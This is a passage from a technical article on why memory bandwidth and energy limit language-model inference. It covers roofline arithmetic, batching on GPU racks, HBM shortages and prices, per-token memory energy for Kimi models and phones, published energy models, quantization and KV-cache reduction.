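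The trend has recently reversed. Kimi K2 needed 32 gigabytes per token in July 2025, and Kimi K3 needed more than four times as much a year later. Within one GPU generation, from the B200 to the B300, Nvidia raised memory capacity by half but left bandwidth at 8 terabytes per second.

### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline

Whether memory or arithmetic limits a program depends on how much arithmetic the program does with each byte it reads. Gholami and colleagues call this ratio arithmetic intensity:

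arithmetic intensity = arithmetic operations ÷ bytes read from or written to memory

A chip can only work as fast as its arithmetic units allow, and only as fast as its memory supplies data. Its attainable speed is therefore the smaller of two values:

attainable speed = min(peak speed, bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Engineers call this the roofline model. On a graph with arithmetic intensity on the horizontal axis, attainable speed rises in a straight line while bandwidth limits it, then stays flat at the chip's peak. The line flattens where arithmetic intensity equals the peak speed divided by the bandwidth. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* recommends the method for judging how well a chip suits a program.

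SemiAnalysis lists the B200 at 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. Its memory delivers 8 trillion bytes per second, so a workload must do 1,125 operations per byte read from memory to use all of the chip's compute. At batch size 1, a model with 4-bit weights does 4 operations per byte, because each weight takes up half a byte and is used for one multiplication and one addition.

| Requests that share each read | Operations per byte | Attainable speed (trillion per second) | Share of peak |
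|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 32 | 0.4% |
| 32 | 128 | 1,024 | 11% |
| 281 | about 1,125 | 9,000 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 9,000 | 100% |

The calculation leaves out the KV cache and assumes a dense model. A mixture of experts needs larger batches.

Gholami and colleagues showed the effect by running two kinds of language model on an Intel server processor. BERT, a Google model from 2018, reads a whole text at once, much as today's models do in prefill. GPT-2 writes one token at a time, as in decode. The smallest BERT model and GPT-2 have nearly the same structure and need about as many arithmetic operations for a text of the same length. With 8-bit numbers and a batch size of 1, GPT-2 took much longer at every length they tried.

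Processing a text of 512 tokens requires reading BERT's weights from memory once and reading GPT-2's 512 times. GPT-2's arithmetic intensity was orders of magnitude lower, so the processor spent most of its time waiting for memory. A batch size of 1 is the worst case, and Gholami and colleagues note that the result may not hold for large batches or for tasks that are mostly prefill, such as summarising long documents.

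### When a rack of GPUs reaches the memory wall

Epoch AI's model of a rack running Kimi K2.6 shows how far batching moves the limit. It considers requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, and assumes that each phase takes as long as the slower of its arithmetic and its data movement. For a batch of B users on 72 B200-class GPUs, the times are:

- prefill arithmetic: about 1 millisecond × B
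- prefill data movement: about 0.9 milliseconds, almost regardless of B
- decode arithmetic: about 0.5 milliseconds × B
- decode data movement: 868 milliseconds + 0.5 milliseconds × B

Reading 500 gigabytes of weights 1,000 times, once for each output token, takes 868 milliseconds. The rest of the decode traffic comes from the users' KV caches.

Servers overlap the prefill of one batch with the decode of another, so that prefill uses the arithmetic units that decode leaves idle. The total time is then the longer of 1.5 × B milliseconds for arithmetic and 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds for data movement, which are equal at 869 users. Below 869 users, memory limits the rack and each additional user makes it more efficient, while above that arithmetic is the limit.

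At the crossover, the weights and caches take up about 0.74 terabytes, or 6% of the rack's memory. The operator needs all the rack's HBM stacks for their bandwidth, and can use the spare capacity to keep the caches of paused conversations.

Memory limits a real rack over a much wider range of loads than it would if GPUs reached their rated performance. Epoch AI compared the model with 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5 and found that GPUs achieved about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed but only 30% of their rated bandwidth, a figure that also includes time spent on communication between GPUs. Correcting for both raises the crossover from 869 to about 4,500 users.

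Longer inputs instead lower the crossover. Epoch AI puts it at only 130 users for 25,000 input tokens, because the arithmetic for attention grows with the square of the text length. This seems to conflict with a later remark in the same article that long-context requests are more deeply memory-bound. Both can be true if the server already has most of the text in its cache, as when a coding agent resends the same files with each step. The server can then skip most of the prefill but still has to read the long cache for every output token.

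*Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) also finds that agent tasks differ substantially in how much memory bandwidth and capacity they need relative to the arithmetic they perform, and argues that data centres should therefore combine different kinds of hardware.

### Faster growth in bandwidth since 2022

Epoch AI's estimates suggest that the total memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips has been growing faster than their computing capacity, a reversal of the trend up to 2022. AI chips shipped since 2022 have an estimated combined bandwidth of 70 million terabytes per second, equal to that of nearly 9 million B200s, and this total has grown 4.1-fold a year. Computing capacity has grown 3.4-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's article on the compute crunch.

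Epoch AI multiplied the number of chips of each type by the bandwidth in the makers' specifications. The main difficulty was that Nvidia reports H100 and H200 sales together, although the H200 has 43% more bandwidth. Epoch AI estimated the split from six public clues, such as the date of the first deliveries and reports of H200 inventory. When it varied the uncertain specifications, the estimated growth stayed between 4.0 and 4.5 times a year. The estimate covers chips shipped, some of which may not be running yet, and leaves out smaller makers such as Groq and Cerebras.

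Total bandwidth grew faster than total compute, so the average chip must have gained bandwidth relative to its compute. Adding more chips of the same kind would have raised both in proportion. The clearest example is the H200, which combines the H100's processor with faster memory. Buyers switched to it during 2024, which raised the fleet's bandwidth without adding any compute per chip.

The B200 then roughly preserved the balance between bandwidth and arithmetic speed, with 2.4 times the bandwidth of the H100 and about 2.25 times its speed in 8-bit arithmetic. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* reports that bandwidth typically rises by a factor of two to three with each new generation of GPUs, but that memory latency, the delay before the first data arrive, has not improved.

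These specifications account for only part of the difference between Epoch AI's two rates. If bandwidth grew 4.1 times a year and arithmetic 3.4 times, the average chip would have 1.75 times as much bandwidth per operation after three years, and no Nvidia chip since the H100 has come close to that. Chips from other makers, such as Google's memory-heavy TPU v7, may explain some of the rest. The two rates also come from separate estimates, which may not start from the same base. The data support the claim that bandwidth has kept up with arithmetic since 2022, but not that it gains 20% a year on arithmetic.

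The number format also matters. A rack of B300s has the same memory bandwidth as a rack of B200s but does 1,080 instead of 720 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second. For 4-bit models, the corner of the roofline has therefore moved from 1,250 to 1,875 operations per byte, and memory bandwidth is again falling behind compute. Such shifts are unlikely to continue for long, because there is little or no room to go below 4 bits, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

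In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported an even larger difference for the latest year, with the capacity to run AI agents growing 4.6-fold and 8-bit computing capacity 2.6-fold. The figure for agents comes from a new index that takes account of memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic, so faster links between GPUs may explain part of the gain. Growth in a single year can also depend heavily on when one new product reaches the market.

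| Comparison | Period | Arithmetic, per year | Bandwidth, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server hardware, Gholami and colleagues | 20 years | 1.7× | 1.3× |
| Nvidia GPUs at 64 bits, Ma and Patterson | 2012–2022 | 1.55× | 1.3× |
| All AI chips shipped, Epoch AI | since 2022 | 3.4× | 4.1× |
| All AI chips, Epoch AI | latest year | 2.6× | 4.6× (capacity to run agents) |

The upper two rows give rates for single processors and the lower two give rates for the whole fleet, so rates are comparable only within a row. A larger fleet serves more users but does not raise the speed for any one of them, because that speed depends on the chips that hold the model.

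### The price of more memory

Chipmakers achieved much of the gain in bandwidth by adding more memory stacks. Between the H100 and the B200, the number of HBM stacks rose from five to eight, and the bandwidth of each stack rose by about half, from 0.67 to 1 terabyte per second. The added stacks therefore contributed slightly more to the gain than the higher speed of each stack.

According to Ma and Patterson, the price of HBM per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth both rose 1.35-fold between 2023 and 2025. For ordinary DDR4 memory, the price per gigabyte fell to 54% of its 2022 level by 2025, and the price per unit of bandwidth fell to 45%.

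Epoch AI estimates that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from 52% of component spending in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025 for chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Each share could be about four percentage points higher or lower if only the price of HBM is uncertain. If HBM prices are off in one direction and all other component prices in the other, the ranges widen to 42–62% and 54–73% and overlap, but this is unlikely. Total spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

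Processor dies account for only about 13% of the spending, which helps explain why makers sell chips whose arithmetic units are idle for much of decode. These units cost relatively little and are useful in prefill and training, while adding enough bandwidth to keep them busy during decode would mean buying more of the most expensive component.

Chipmakers can't always buy more HBM even if they are willing to pay. Epoch AI estimates that the same four companies used over 90% of the world's HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of the most advanced processor dies. They could get more dies by outbidding phone and computer makers, but there were almost no other buyers to outbid for HBM. Until early 2025, the main bottleneck was advanced packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory. HBM became the main bottleneck after TSMC, which does most of this packaging, expanded its capacity. In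 December 2025, a Micron executive described the gap between demand and supply as the most significant in 25 years in the industry.

The shortage spread to other kinds of memory in 2026, because the same companies make HBM and ordinary DRAM from the same kind of silicon wafers. TechInsights' *The Critical Role of High-Bandwidth Memory in Next-Gen AI Datacentre Networking* (2026) estimates that HBM takes three to four times as many wafers per bit as DDR5. At that ratio, the 288 gigabytes in one B300 displace 860 to 1,150 gigabytes of DDR5, enough for 54 to 72 laptops with 16 gigabytes each. *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, projects that data centres will take about 70% of the world's memory output in 2026. In June, associations of carmakers, retailers and medical device manufacturers asked the US government to act on the shortage.

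SK Hynix, the largest producer of HBM, has sold its entire output for 2026. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for its new production lines and the lithography machines for them. CSIS estimates that a new memory factory costs $15 to 20 billion and takes several years to build, and it cites forecasts that the shortage will last until at least 2027.

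## What one generated token costs in memory energy

Generating one token with a trillion-parameter model takes about 0.04 joules of memory energy when nearly 900 users share a rack of Nvidia GPUs. On a phone, a model less than a hundredth of that size takes about 0.2 joules per token, because the phone reads all the model's weights for a single user. The number of users therefore often matters more than the size of the model, and for long texts the KV cache can matter more than either.

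### The formula

Because the users in a batch share each reading of the weights but not of the KV cache, the memory energy for one token is

memory energy per token = energy per bit × (weight bits read ÷ batch size + KV-cache bits read)

A larger batch shrinks only the first term in the brackets. The formula leaves out the cache entry that each step writes, which is thousands of times smaller than the cache the step reads.

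*Upright DRAM on Logic* (Long, Hao and colleagues, 2026) simulates a chip with HBM beside it, which provides a check on the formula. The chip runs Qwen3 32B, a dense model with 32 billion parameters, at 8 bits and a batch size of 32. Each step reads 32 gigabytes of weights to generate 32 tokens, or 8 billion bits per token. The simulated memory uses 44.7 millijoules per token, which is 5.6 picojoules (pJ) per bit, or slightly less after allowing for the short cache. This is between the two values for HBM in the examples below, which are 6.5 pJ per bit from the H200 stress test and 3 pJ per bit from the rough specifications of HBM4.

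### Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 GPUs

The other inputs come from Epoch AI's model of Nvidia's 72-GPU GB200 rack, taken at its crossover of 869 users. The 4-bit weights take up 500 gigabytes. With 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens, each user's cache holds about 8,500 tokens on average and takes up 265 mebibytes (278 million bytes). The calculation then has four steps:

- one full reading of the weights: 4 trillion bits × 6.5 pJ = 26 J
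- each user's share of that reading: 26 J ÷ 869 = 0.030 J
- one reading of the user's cache: 2.2 billion bits × 6.5 pJ = 0.0145 J
- total per token: 0.044 J

An answer of 1,000 tokens takes 44 joules of memory energy, as much as a 10-watt light bulb uses in 4.4 seconds.

Beyond 869 users, the rack produces no more tokens per second, but memory energy per token continues to fall. The weights and the cache take equal energy per token at about 1,800 users, and larger batches save little after that. At 4,500 users, the crossover at the speeds that real GPUs reach, the weights take 0.006 J per token and the cache still takes 0.0145 J.

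### Longer texts and a larger model

A text of 128,000 tokens has a cache about 15 times as large, 4.2 gigabytes, and the processor reads all of it for every new token. That takes 0.22 J, seven times as much as the user's share of the weights. Reading the weights and reading the cache take equal energy at only about 120 users, so a server that handles long documents or coding sessions gains little from larger batches. The calculation assumes the server already holds the cache and can skip the prefill.

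One full reading of Kimi K3's 1,480 gigabytes of weights takes 77 J, or 0.089 J for each of 869 users. The size of its cache is harder to estimate. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) examined the model's published configuration and found that only 24 of its 93 layers keep keys and values for every token. The other 69 keep a summary whose size does not grow with the text. If each of the 24 layers stores as much per token as one of Kimi K2.6's 61 layers, K3's cache is about 40% as large as K2.6's. The table uses this assumption and ignores the fixed-size summaries.

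| Model and context, 869 users | Weights (J per token) | KV cache (J per token) | Total at 6.5 pJ/bit | Total at 3 pJ/bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, 8,500 tokens | 0.030 | 0.0145 | 0.044 J | 0.020 J |
| Kimi K2.6, 128,000 tokens | 0.030 | 0.22 | 0.25 J | 0.11 J |
| Kimi K3, 8,500 tokens | 0.089 | 0.006 | 0.094 J | 0.043 J |
| Kimi K3, 128,000 tokens | 0.089 | 0.086 | 0.17 J | 0.08 J |

K3 has 2.8 times as many parameters as K2.6. It uses about twice as much memory energy per token on the shorter texts, but about 30% less on the longer ones. For long texts, the design of the attention layers affects memory energy more than the parameter count does.

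Measurements on much smaller models follow the same pattern. In *SweetSpot*, Pizzini Cavagna, Esposito and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.2 1B on an Nvidia H100 with 1,000 requests of 64 input tokens each. When they raised the maximum batch size from 64 to 1,024, the highest efficiency rose from 49 to 121 tokens per joule. With answers of 4,096 tokens, raising the maximum from 256 to 1,024 increased efficiency only from 47 to 52 tokens per joule. They attribute this smaller gain to the memory bandwidth that long decodes need.

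Because batch size has such a large effect, memory that uses more energy per bit can still produce more tokens per joule. Karfakis and colleagues simulated up to 16 GPUs running a 235-billion-parameter mixture of experts, with either 40 gigabytes of HBM per GPU or 128 gigabytes of GDDR7 graphics memory at the same bandwidth. GDDR7 used 18.5 pJ per bit over the whole path, compared with 13.1 for HBM. When each user had to receive more than 20 tokens per second, batches were small with either memory, and HBM produced 12% to 15% more tokens per joule. Between 6 and 20 tokens per second, the larger GDDR7 had room for more users' caches and produced up to 2.3 times as many tokens per joule.

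### Why mixture of experts saves little in large batches

Kimi K2.6 uses only 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token. Generating a token for a single user therefore requires reading 16 gigabytes of weights instead of all 500, which takes 0.83 J instead of 26 J. But different users' tokens need different experts, so the saving shrinks as the batch grows.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*, the description published with the weights, lists 384 experts in each layer that has them, of which a token uses 8. The chance that a particular token does not use a particular expert is 1 − 8/384, or about 98%. If the tokens choose independently and evenly, the share of experts that none of B tokens uses is

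unused share = (1 − 8/384)^B

For B = 100 this is about 12%, so the server has to read about 88% of the experts in every layer. Each expert has three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048 weights, or about 44 million weights, and the experts in all 60 layers make up almost the entire model. Of the 32 billion active parameters, about 21 billion belong to the 8 chosen experts per layer. The other 11 billion, which include the attention weights, are used for every token. The table shows the sum of the two parts at 4 bits per weight.

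| Users | Share of experts read | Weights read per step (GB) | Weights read per token (GB) | Energy for weights at 6.5 pJ/bit (J per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 16 | 16 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 19% | 99 | 9.9 | 0.52 |
| 32 | 49% | 248 | 7.7 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 88% | 440 | 4.4 | 0.23 |
| 300 | 99.8% | 499 | 1.7 | 0.09 |
| 869 | 100% | 500 | 0.6 | 0.03 |

The mixture of experts, with a trillion parameters, reads 31 times fewer weights than a dense model of the same size for one user, half as many for 32 users, and practically the same number for 300 or more. At 869 users, it reads 31 times as much as a dense model with 32 billion parameters. In large batches, memory traffic therefore grows in proportion to all the parameters, not only the active ones.

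Going from 1 user to 100 therefore cuts the energy for weights only 3.6-fold, compared with 100-fold in a dense model. Going from 100 to 869 users cuts the total energy, including the cache, 5.5-fold. If energy per bit falls by 6% a year, the central estimate for HBM, memory makers would need about 28 years to achieve the same 5.5-fold reduction.

In real use, the experts chosen for different requests are probably not independent. Requests on the same subject may use some of the same experts, which would lower the number of different experts the server reads. An operator could increase this overlap by grouping similar requests.

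### One user on a phone

A phone serves one user, so it cannot spread the energy of reading the weights over many users. A model with 7 billion parameters at 4 bits takes up 3.5 gigabytes, or 28 billion bits. The low-power DRAM in phones uses about 7 pJ per bit by Ma and Patterson's rough figures, so reading the weights once takes about 0.2 J. At ten tokens per second, the memory draws about 2 watts.

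That is 4.5 times the memory energy per token that Kimi K2.6 uses on the rack, although Kimi has about 140 times as many parameters. Memory bandwidth also limits speed, since ten tokens per second require 35 of the 51 gigabytes per second that one LPDDR5 module delivers. A conversation of 4,000 tokens would add roughly 0.03 J per token if the cache were as large as Llama 3 8B's at 16 bits.

Estimates for phones depend heavily on the assumed weight precision and energy per bit. Li (2025), in *The Immutable Tensor Architecture*, calculated 2.24 J per token for a 7-billion-parameter model on LPDDR5, 11 times as much as in the example above. Storing the weights at 16 bits instead of 4 accounts for a factor of four. The rest comes from assuming 20 pJ per bit, the value Han and colleagues used for low-power DRAM in 2016. At that rate, generating ten tokens per second would take 22 watts, too much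 for any phone. At 0.2 J per token, memory energy still drains the battery noticeably but does not prevent a phone from running the model.

Almost all the energy goes into memory in this case. The model needs 14 billion operations per token, two for each weight. At 0.7 pJ per operation, the figure for the A100's matrix units, the arithmetic takes 0.01 J, about a twentieth of the energy for reading the weights. A phone's arithmetic units may be more or less efficient than the A100's, but only a very large difference would change the result.

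### Memory's share of the total

Memory's share of the energy is smaller in a data centre. In addition to the 0.044 J for reading Kimi K2.6's weights and cache, the GPU uses energy for arithmetic, for moving data across the chip and for being switched on.

The arithmetic for one token takes at most 0.016 J. The 32 billion active weights require 64 billion operations. By Epoch AI's formula, attention over 8,500 tokens adds another 34 billion, because each of 64 heads in each of 61 layers compares the new token with all the earlier ones. Each GPU in the rack can do 10,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second with a power limit of 1,200 watts, so one operation takes at most 0.12 pJ, or 0.24 pJ at the 8 bits used for attention. An A100 doing the same work at 16 bits would need about four times as much energy.

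*From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) uses a published value of 11.7 pJ per bit for the whole path from HBM on the H100. If the memory itself accounts for 6.5 pJ of that, moving the data across the GPU takes the other 5.2 pJ. Kimi K2.6 reads 6.8 billion bits per token at 869 users, so this movement takes about 0.035 J per token.

**Idle power.** A GPU draws power even when it does no work, so slower generation adds more idle energy to each token. Epoch AI estimates that a real rack would produce about 400,000 output tokens per second. At that speed, every 100 watts of idle power per GPU adds 0.018 J to each token. The table assumes 100 watts.

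| Part | Energy (J per token) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reading HBM | 0.044 | 39% |
| Moving the data across the GPU | 0.035 | 31% |
| Arithmetic (upper limit) | 0.016 | 14% |
| Idle power (assumed) | 0.018 | 16% |
| Total | 0.113 | 100% |

Memory takes about 40% of the GPU's energy in decode, or about 70% if moving the data across the chip counts as part of the access. Long and colleagues find a lower share, at most 33% in decode, but they assume that the processor always draws its maximum of 792 watts, which they call an upper limit. In prefill they find at most 6%.

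A whole request also includes prefill, the processing of input tokens. Each output token in the example comes with eight input tokens, and by Epoch AI's formulas, processing those takes about 640 billion operations, or up to 0.09 J. Including prefill brings the total to 0.2 J per output token and lowers HBM's share from 39% to about 22%. A service in which users send long new texts and receive short answers spends most of its energy on arithmetic, while one that writes long answers or reuses a stored cache spends most of it on moving data.

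Idle power matters most when few people use a server. *The 1/W Law* (2026) takes over a curve for the H100 from earlier measurements:

power = idle power + range ÷ (1 + e^(4.2 − log₂ b))

Here b is the number of requests in progress and the range is the difference between idle and full power. In the formula, power is halfway through the range at about 18 requests, where the article describes it as saturating, and reaches 90% of the range only at about 84. Between 18 and 84 requests, the power above idle rises 1.8-fold and idle power stays the same, while the number of tokens per step rises 4.7-fold. The energy per token therefore falls as long as each step does not become much slower.

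### What the energy models of 2026 can and cannot tell

Three groups published models in 2026 that predict the energy of running a language model. The models differ mainly in how much they rely on the measurements they are supposed to predict.

| Model | Method | Tests | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TokenJoule (Karfakis and colleagues) | Counts the work of each part of the GPU and multiplies it by published energy values | A100, 127 runs on one GPU and 59 on several | 3% to 7% |
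| From Tokens to Watt-hours (Vartziotis and colleagues) | Simpler counts, with correction factors fitted to measurements | H100, four model sizes | 5% to 27% for single models |
| SweetSpot (Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues) | Fits six coefficients for each language model | H100, 13 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters | 1.8% |

SweetSpot has the lowest error, but that says the least about its ability to predict. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues measured each model with input and output lengths from 64 to 4,096 tokens, and then fitted this formula to the results, where i is the number of input tokens and o the number of output tokens:

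energy per output token = θ₀ + θ₁i²/o + θ₂i + θ₃i/o + θ₄o + θ₅/o

The error measures how well the curve fits the same data used to set its coefficients. A different GPU, batch size or language model needs new coefficients. The fit also cannot separate memory from arithmetic, because reading a cache and calculating with it both grow with the length of the text and end up in the same coefficients. The paper first derives the formula from arithmetic alone, with an error of 2.3%. Counting memory accesses added only the last term, θ₅/o, and lowered the error to 1.8%. This is weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that memory accesses are as important as arithmetic.

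SweetSpot's best-known result, a 33-fold difference in efficiency between the best and worst lengths, also needs some care because the formula divides all the energy, including the energy for the input, by the number of output tokens. A request with 4,096 input and 64 output tokens looks very inefficient by this measure, mostly because each output token is charged with the prefill energy of 64 input tokens.

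Falcon-RW 7B, the least efficient model tested, reached at best 2.25 tokens per joule with 10 requests and 18.8 with 1,000, or 0.44 and 0.05 J per token. By the formula at the start of this section, reading its 16-bit weights over the H100's whole path takes about 0.13 J per token with 10 requests, about 30% of the measured energy. Idle power and underused arithmetic units probably explain much of the rest.

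Vartziotis and colleagues add the energy for arithmetic to the energy for reading and writing HBM, and correct the memory part with factors that grow with model size. Their estimates differ by 5% to 27% from another group's measurements, but this comparison is not an independent test because they used the same measurements to set the factors.

Two of their assumptions also make arithmetic look more important than it is. They count six operations per parameter per token, the usual figure for training, but running a model takes two. They also assume that each request runs alone, yet they count less than one full reading of the weights for a whole request, such as a tenth of a reading for a model with 24 billion parameters. A lone request that generates 500 tokens would read the weights about 500 times.

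The measured requests cannot have run alone. For a 70-billion-parameter model, a request with 500 input and 500 output tokens took 0.179 watt-hours, or 1.3 J per output token. Reading 16-bit weights for a single user would take 13 J per token on an H100, so at least ten requests must have shared each read of the weights. The energy model's totals may still be useful for comparing language models on similar servers, but its finding that arithmetic takes most of the energy for short answers does not apply to a single user.

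TokenJoule is the most useful of the three for questions about memory, because its coefficients are not fitted to the runs it predicts. It calculates how the GPU divides each multiplication into blocks, which data is still in the L2 cache and how many bytes must come from HBM. Karfakis and colleagues checked those counts separately against the hardware counters of A100 and H100 GPUs in 151 runs, and found average errors of 3.3% and 6.6%. This check can reveal errors in the counts that opposite errors in the energy values would otherwise cancel out. On 81 runs that another group had measured, TokenJoule's energy error was 9.5%, compared with 16.1% for that group's own fitted model.

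Their measurements are also evidence against the common shortcut of estimating a GPU's energy use by multiplying its average power by the running time. Among A100 runs whose running times were within 10% of one another, the energy per GPU differed by up to 6.6-fold. A GPU that spends its time waiting for memory can take as long as one that calculates at full speed.

No measurement has yet isolated memory's share of the energy on a server under normal load. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) compares the H100 with the H200, which has more and faster memory, but the two GPUs tested also differ in arithmetic speed and power limit, so the paper treats the result as a comparison of whole systems.

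### Training

Training, like prefill, processes all the tokens of a text at once, so it uses each weight many more times per memory read than decode does. A GPU training on a text of 8,192 tokens can use each weight 8,192 times in one pass. On the A100, this reduces the energy for fetching a 16-bit weight to 0.03 pJ per use, a small fraction of the energy for the arithmetic.

Memory still uses energy in training. The GPU has to store each layer's intermediate results and read them back when it calculates how to adjust the weights. It has to recalculate any that do not fit in memory. In Karfakis and colleagues' simulation of 64 GPUs training Llama 3 70B, doubling the memory capacity saved 28% of the energy, a larger saving than from doubling the bandwidth or the arithmetic speed.

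Lower-energy memory access helps training less than it helps decode. In another of their simulations, memory stacked directly on a processor of the A100's size, with a 250-watt limit, raised decode speed to 1.85 times that of a 400-watt A100. Training speed rose only to 1.17 times the A100's, because the arithmetic units had not improved.

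## What can narrow the gap

Developers can cut the memory energy used per token by reducing the number of bits the processor reads for it. They can store each weight in fewer bits, shrink the KV cache or get several tokens from one read, and released models already use all three methods. Chipmakers can lower the energy per bit by placing memory and arithmetic closer together, but in late 2026 most designs that would lower it by a large factor are still prototypes or simulations.

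### Shorter and fewer weights

To store a weight in 4 bits, engineers pick 16 permitted values, round the weight to the nearest one and store only that value's position in the list. Some parts of a network have much larger weights than others, so each small block of weights also needs a scale factor. In *1-Bit Wonder*, Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues (2026) gave each block of 64 weights a shared 16-bit factor, which adds a quarter of a bit per weight.

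For a single user, energy falls almost in proportion to the number of bits per weight. *Any-Rate* (2026), a proposal for new weight formats, estimates that Llama 3.1 8B at 4 bits uses 144 millijoules per token on a dedicated chip, and that arithmetic accounts for less than 1% of this. Arithmetic had a larger share in the phone example above, probably because that example was based on a GPU's less efficient arithmetic units.

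Shorter weights can also save a lot of energy on a server. *From Tokens to Energy Flexibility* (2026) compares a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 and 8 bits on A100 GPUs, using the same prompts. The 8-bit version used 42% less GPU energy, or 49% less when each GPU had a power limit of 225 watts. The experiment does not show how much of the saving came from memory, because the 8-bit version also did its arithmetic in 8 bits and may have needed fewer GPUs, whose idle power counted towards the total.

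Loss of quality limits how few bits developers can use. Maskey and colleagues, reviewing earlier methods, conclude that a finished model can be rounded to about 4 bits before its quality drops quickly. *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) reports a slightly lower limit for Mixtral 8×7B. The model's average score on eight tests was 72.7% at 16 bits, 70.9% with its experts at 3 bits and 58.7% with them at 2 bits. Giving the more important experts more bits, while keeping the average at 2, raised the score to 62.6%, about ten points below the 16-bit model.

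Developers lose less accuracy if they simulate the rounding during training, so that the network adapts to it. Moonshot AI did this for Kimi K3's 4-bit weights from the fine-tuning stage onwards. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (Nvidia, 2026) describes a released model for personal computers whose experts use about 2 bits per weight. Nvidia trained this low-bit version to imitate the predictions of the 16-bit version, and it takes up 22 gigabytes instead of 148.

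Nvidia calls this compression "lossy by design". The score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell only from 88.8% to 86.4%, and on a test of work in a computer terminal from 53.9% to 51.0%. But accuracy on a test of factual knowledge fell by more than a fifth, from 21.8% to 16.9%. This fits Li's finding that factual knowledge is harder to compress than other abilities.

A fairer test of short weights holds memory constant instead of the number of parameters. Maskey and colleagues trained three models of about 7.8 gigabytes each on the same data.

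| | 4 billion weights, 16 bits | 12 billion weights, 4 bits | 31 billion weights, 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 33.2% | 50.9% | 51.6% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 27.9% | 48.5% | 45.3% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 12.8% | 15.2% | 18.3% |
| Tokens per second, one user | 89 | 79 | 61 |

The 1-bit model scored highest on nine of the twelve tests, but most of the improvement came from the step from 16 to 4 bits. A formula that Maskey and colleagues fitted to many smaller training runs shows why. It treats a model with N weights of P bits each as equivalent to a full-precision model with fewer weights:

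equivalent weights = N × (1 − e^(−P ÷ 3.32))

Including the scale factors, a 4-bit weight takes up 4.25 bits and is worth 72% of a full weight, while a 1-bit weight takes up 1.25 bits and is worth 31%. Going from 16 bits to 4 makes each bit of memory 2.7 times as valuable, but going from 4 bits to 1 makes it only 1.5 times as valuable again. Even if weights had almost no bits, each bit would be worth at most 1.8 times as much as in the 4-bit format under the formula. The formula is based on runs with models of up to 3.9 billion weights, so it is a rough guide at best for models a thousand times as large.

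The 1-bit model also does more arithmetic, because it has more weights. At 6.5 pJ per bit, reading 7.8 gigabytes takes 0.41 J. At the A100's 0.7 pJ per operation, the arithmetic for a token takes 0.043 J with 31 billion weights and 0.017 J with 12 billion. The difference hardly matters for a single user. If 32 users share each reading, however, reading takes only 0.013 J per token, and the 1-bit model uses nearly twice as much energy in total as the 4-bit one. Very short weights therefore suit phones and laptops better than busy servers. Sharing also removes the speed advantage, which Maskey and colleagues found was absent at a batch size of 256.

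Developers can also remove weights. Nvidia started from a model with 120 billion parameters, dropped the least useful experts, narrowed the rest and trained the result to imitate the original. The resulting 74-billion-parameter model averaged 54.7 across nine tests, against 57.6 for the original.

Little room remains to shrink weights below 4 bits. *Heterogeneous Computing* expects "the 2-bit era" at best, and *On the Expressive Power of Weight Quantization in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the theoretical limit is 1.58 bits, enough to distinguish three values. The 1-bit models of Maskey and colleagues show that quality need not collapse below this limit in practice. Going from 4 bits to 1.58 would make a model about 2.5 times smaller, but open models are growing 60% a year, which would cancel that saving in two years.

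Kimi K3 could also read less data per token when serving a single user. It probably reads 135 gigabytes per token, of which 111 belong to the parts that Moonshot left out of the 4-bit format. Nvidia stores most of the corresponding parts of its own model at 4.5 to 8.5 bits. Storing those parts of Kimi K3 at 8 bits would cut the reading per token by about 40%, though it would hardly change the size of the whole model.

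### A smaller KV cache

Shorter weights do nothing for the KV cache, which dominates memory energy in long conversations. In an ordinary model its size is

cache size = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

The factor of two accounts for storing both keys and values. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) uses this formula to calculate 328 kilobytes per token for Llama 3 70B, so a text of 128,000 tokens needs 42 gigabytes.

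Developers first reduced the number of keys and values a model stores by letting several attention heads share one set, as in Llama 3. Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced, compresses the keys and values of all heads into one short list of numbers and stores only that. Epoch AI estimates that this method needs three to four times as much attention arithmetic for each new token, because the processor compares tokens using the compressed lists, which are longer than the lists for individual heads.

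Sharing and latent attention both reduce the bytes per token, but the cache still grows in proportion to the length of the text. Kimi Delta Attention removes this growth in the layers that use it. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), which describes another model that uses it, explains that each of these layers keeps a table of fixed size. For every new token, the layer looks up the value stored under the token's key, compares it with the new value and writes only the difference into the table. Older information fades at a rate that the network learns separately for each row.

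A table of fixed size cannot keep everything, so for every three layers that use one, both models include one layer of full attention, which can look up any earlier token directly. This shrinks the cache by about 75%. *Exact Linear Attention* (2026) gives a range of 75% to 90% for designs of this kind and reports that, at a million tokens, they generate text more than six times as fast as full attention. *Heterogeneous Computing* noted in January 2026 that no one had fully validated such designs at large scale. Six months later, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 69 layers with fixed-size tables.

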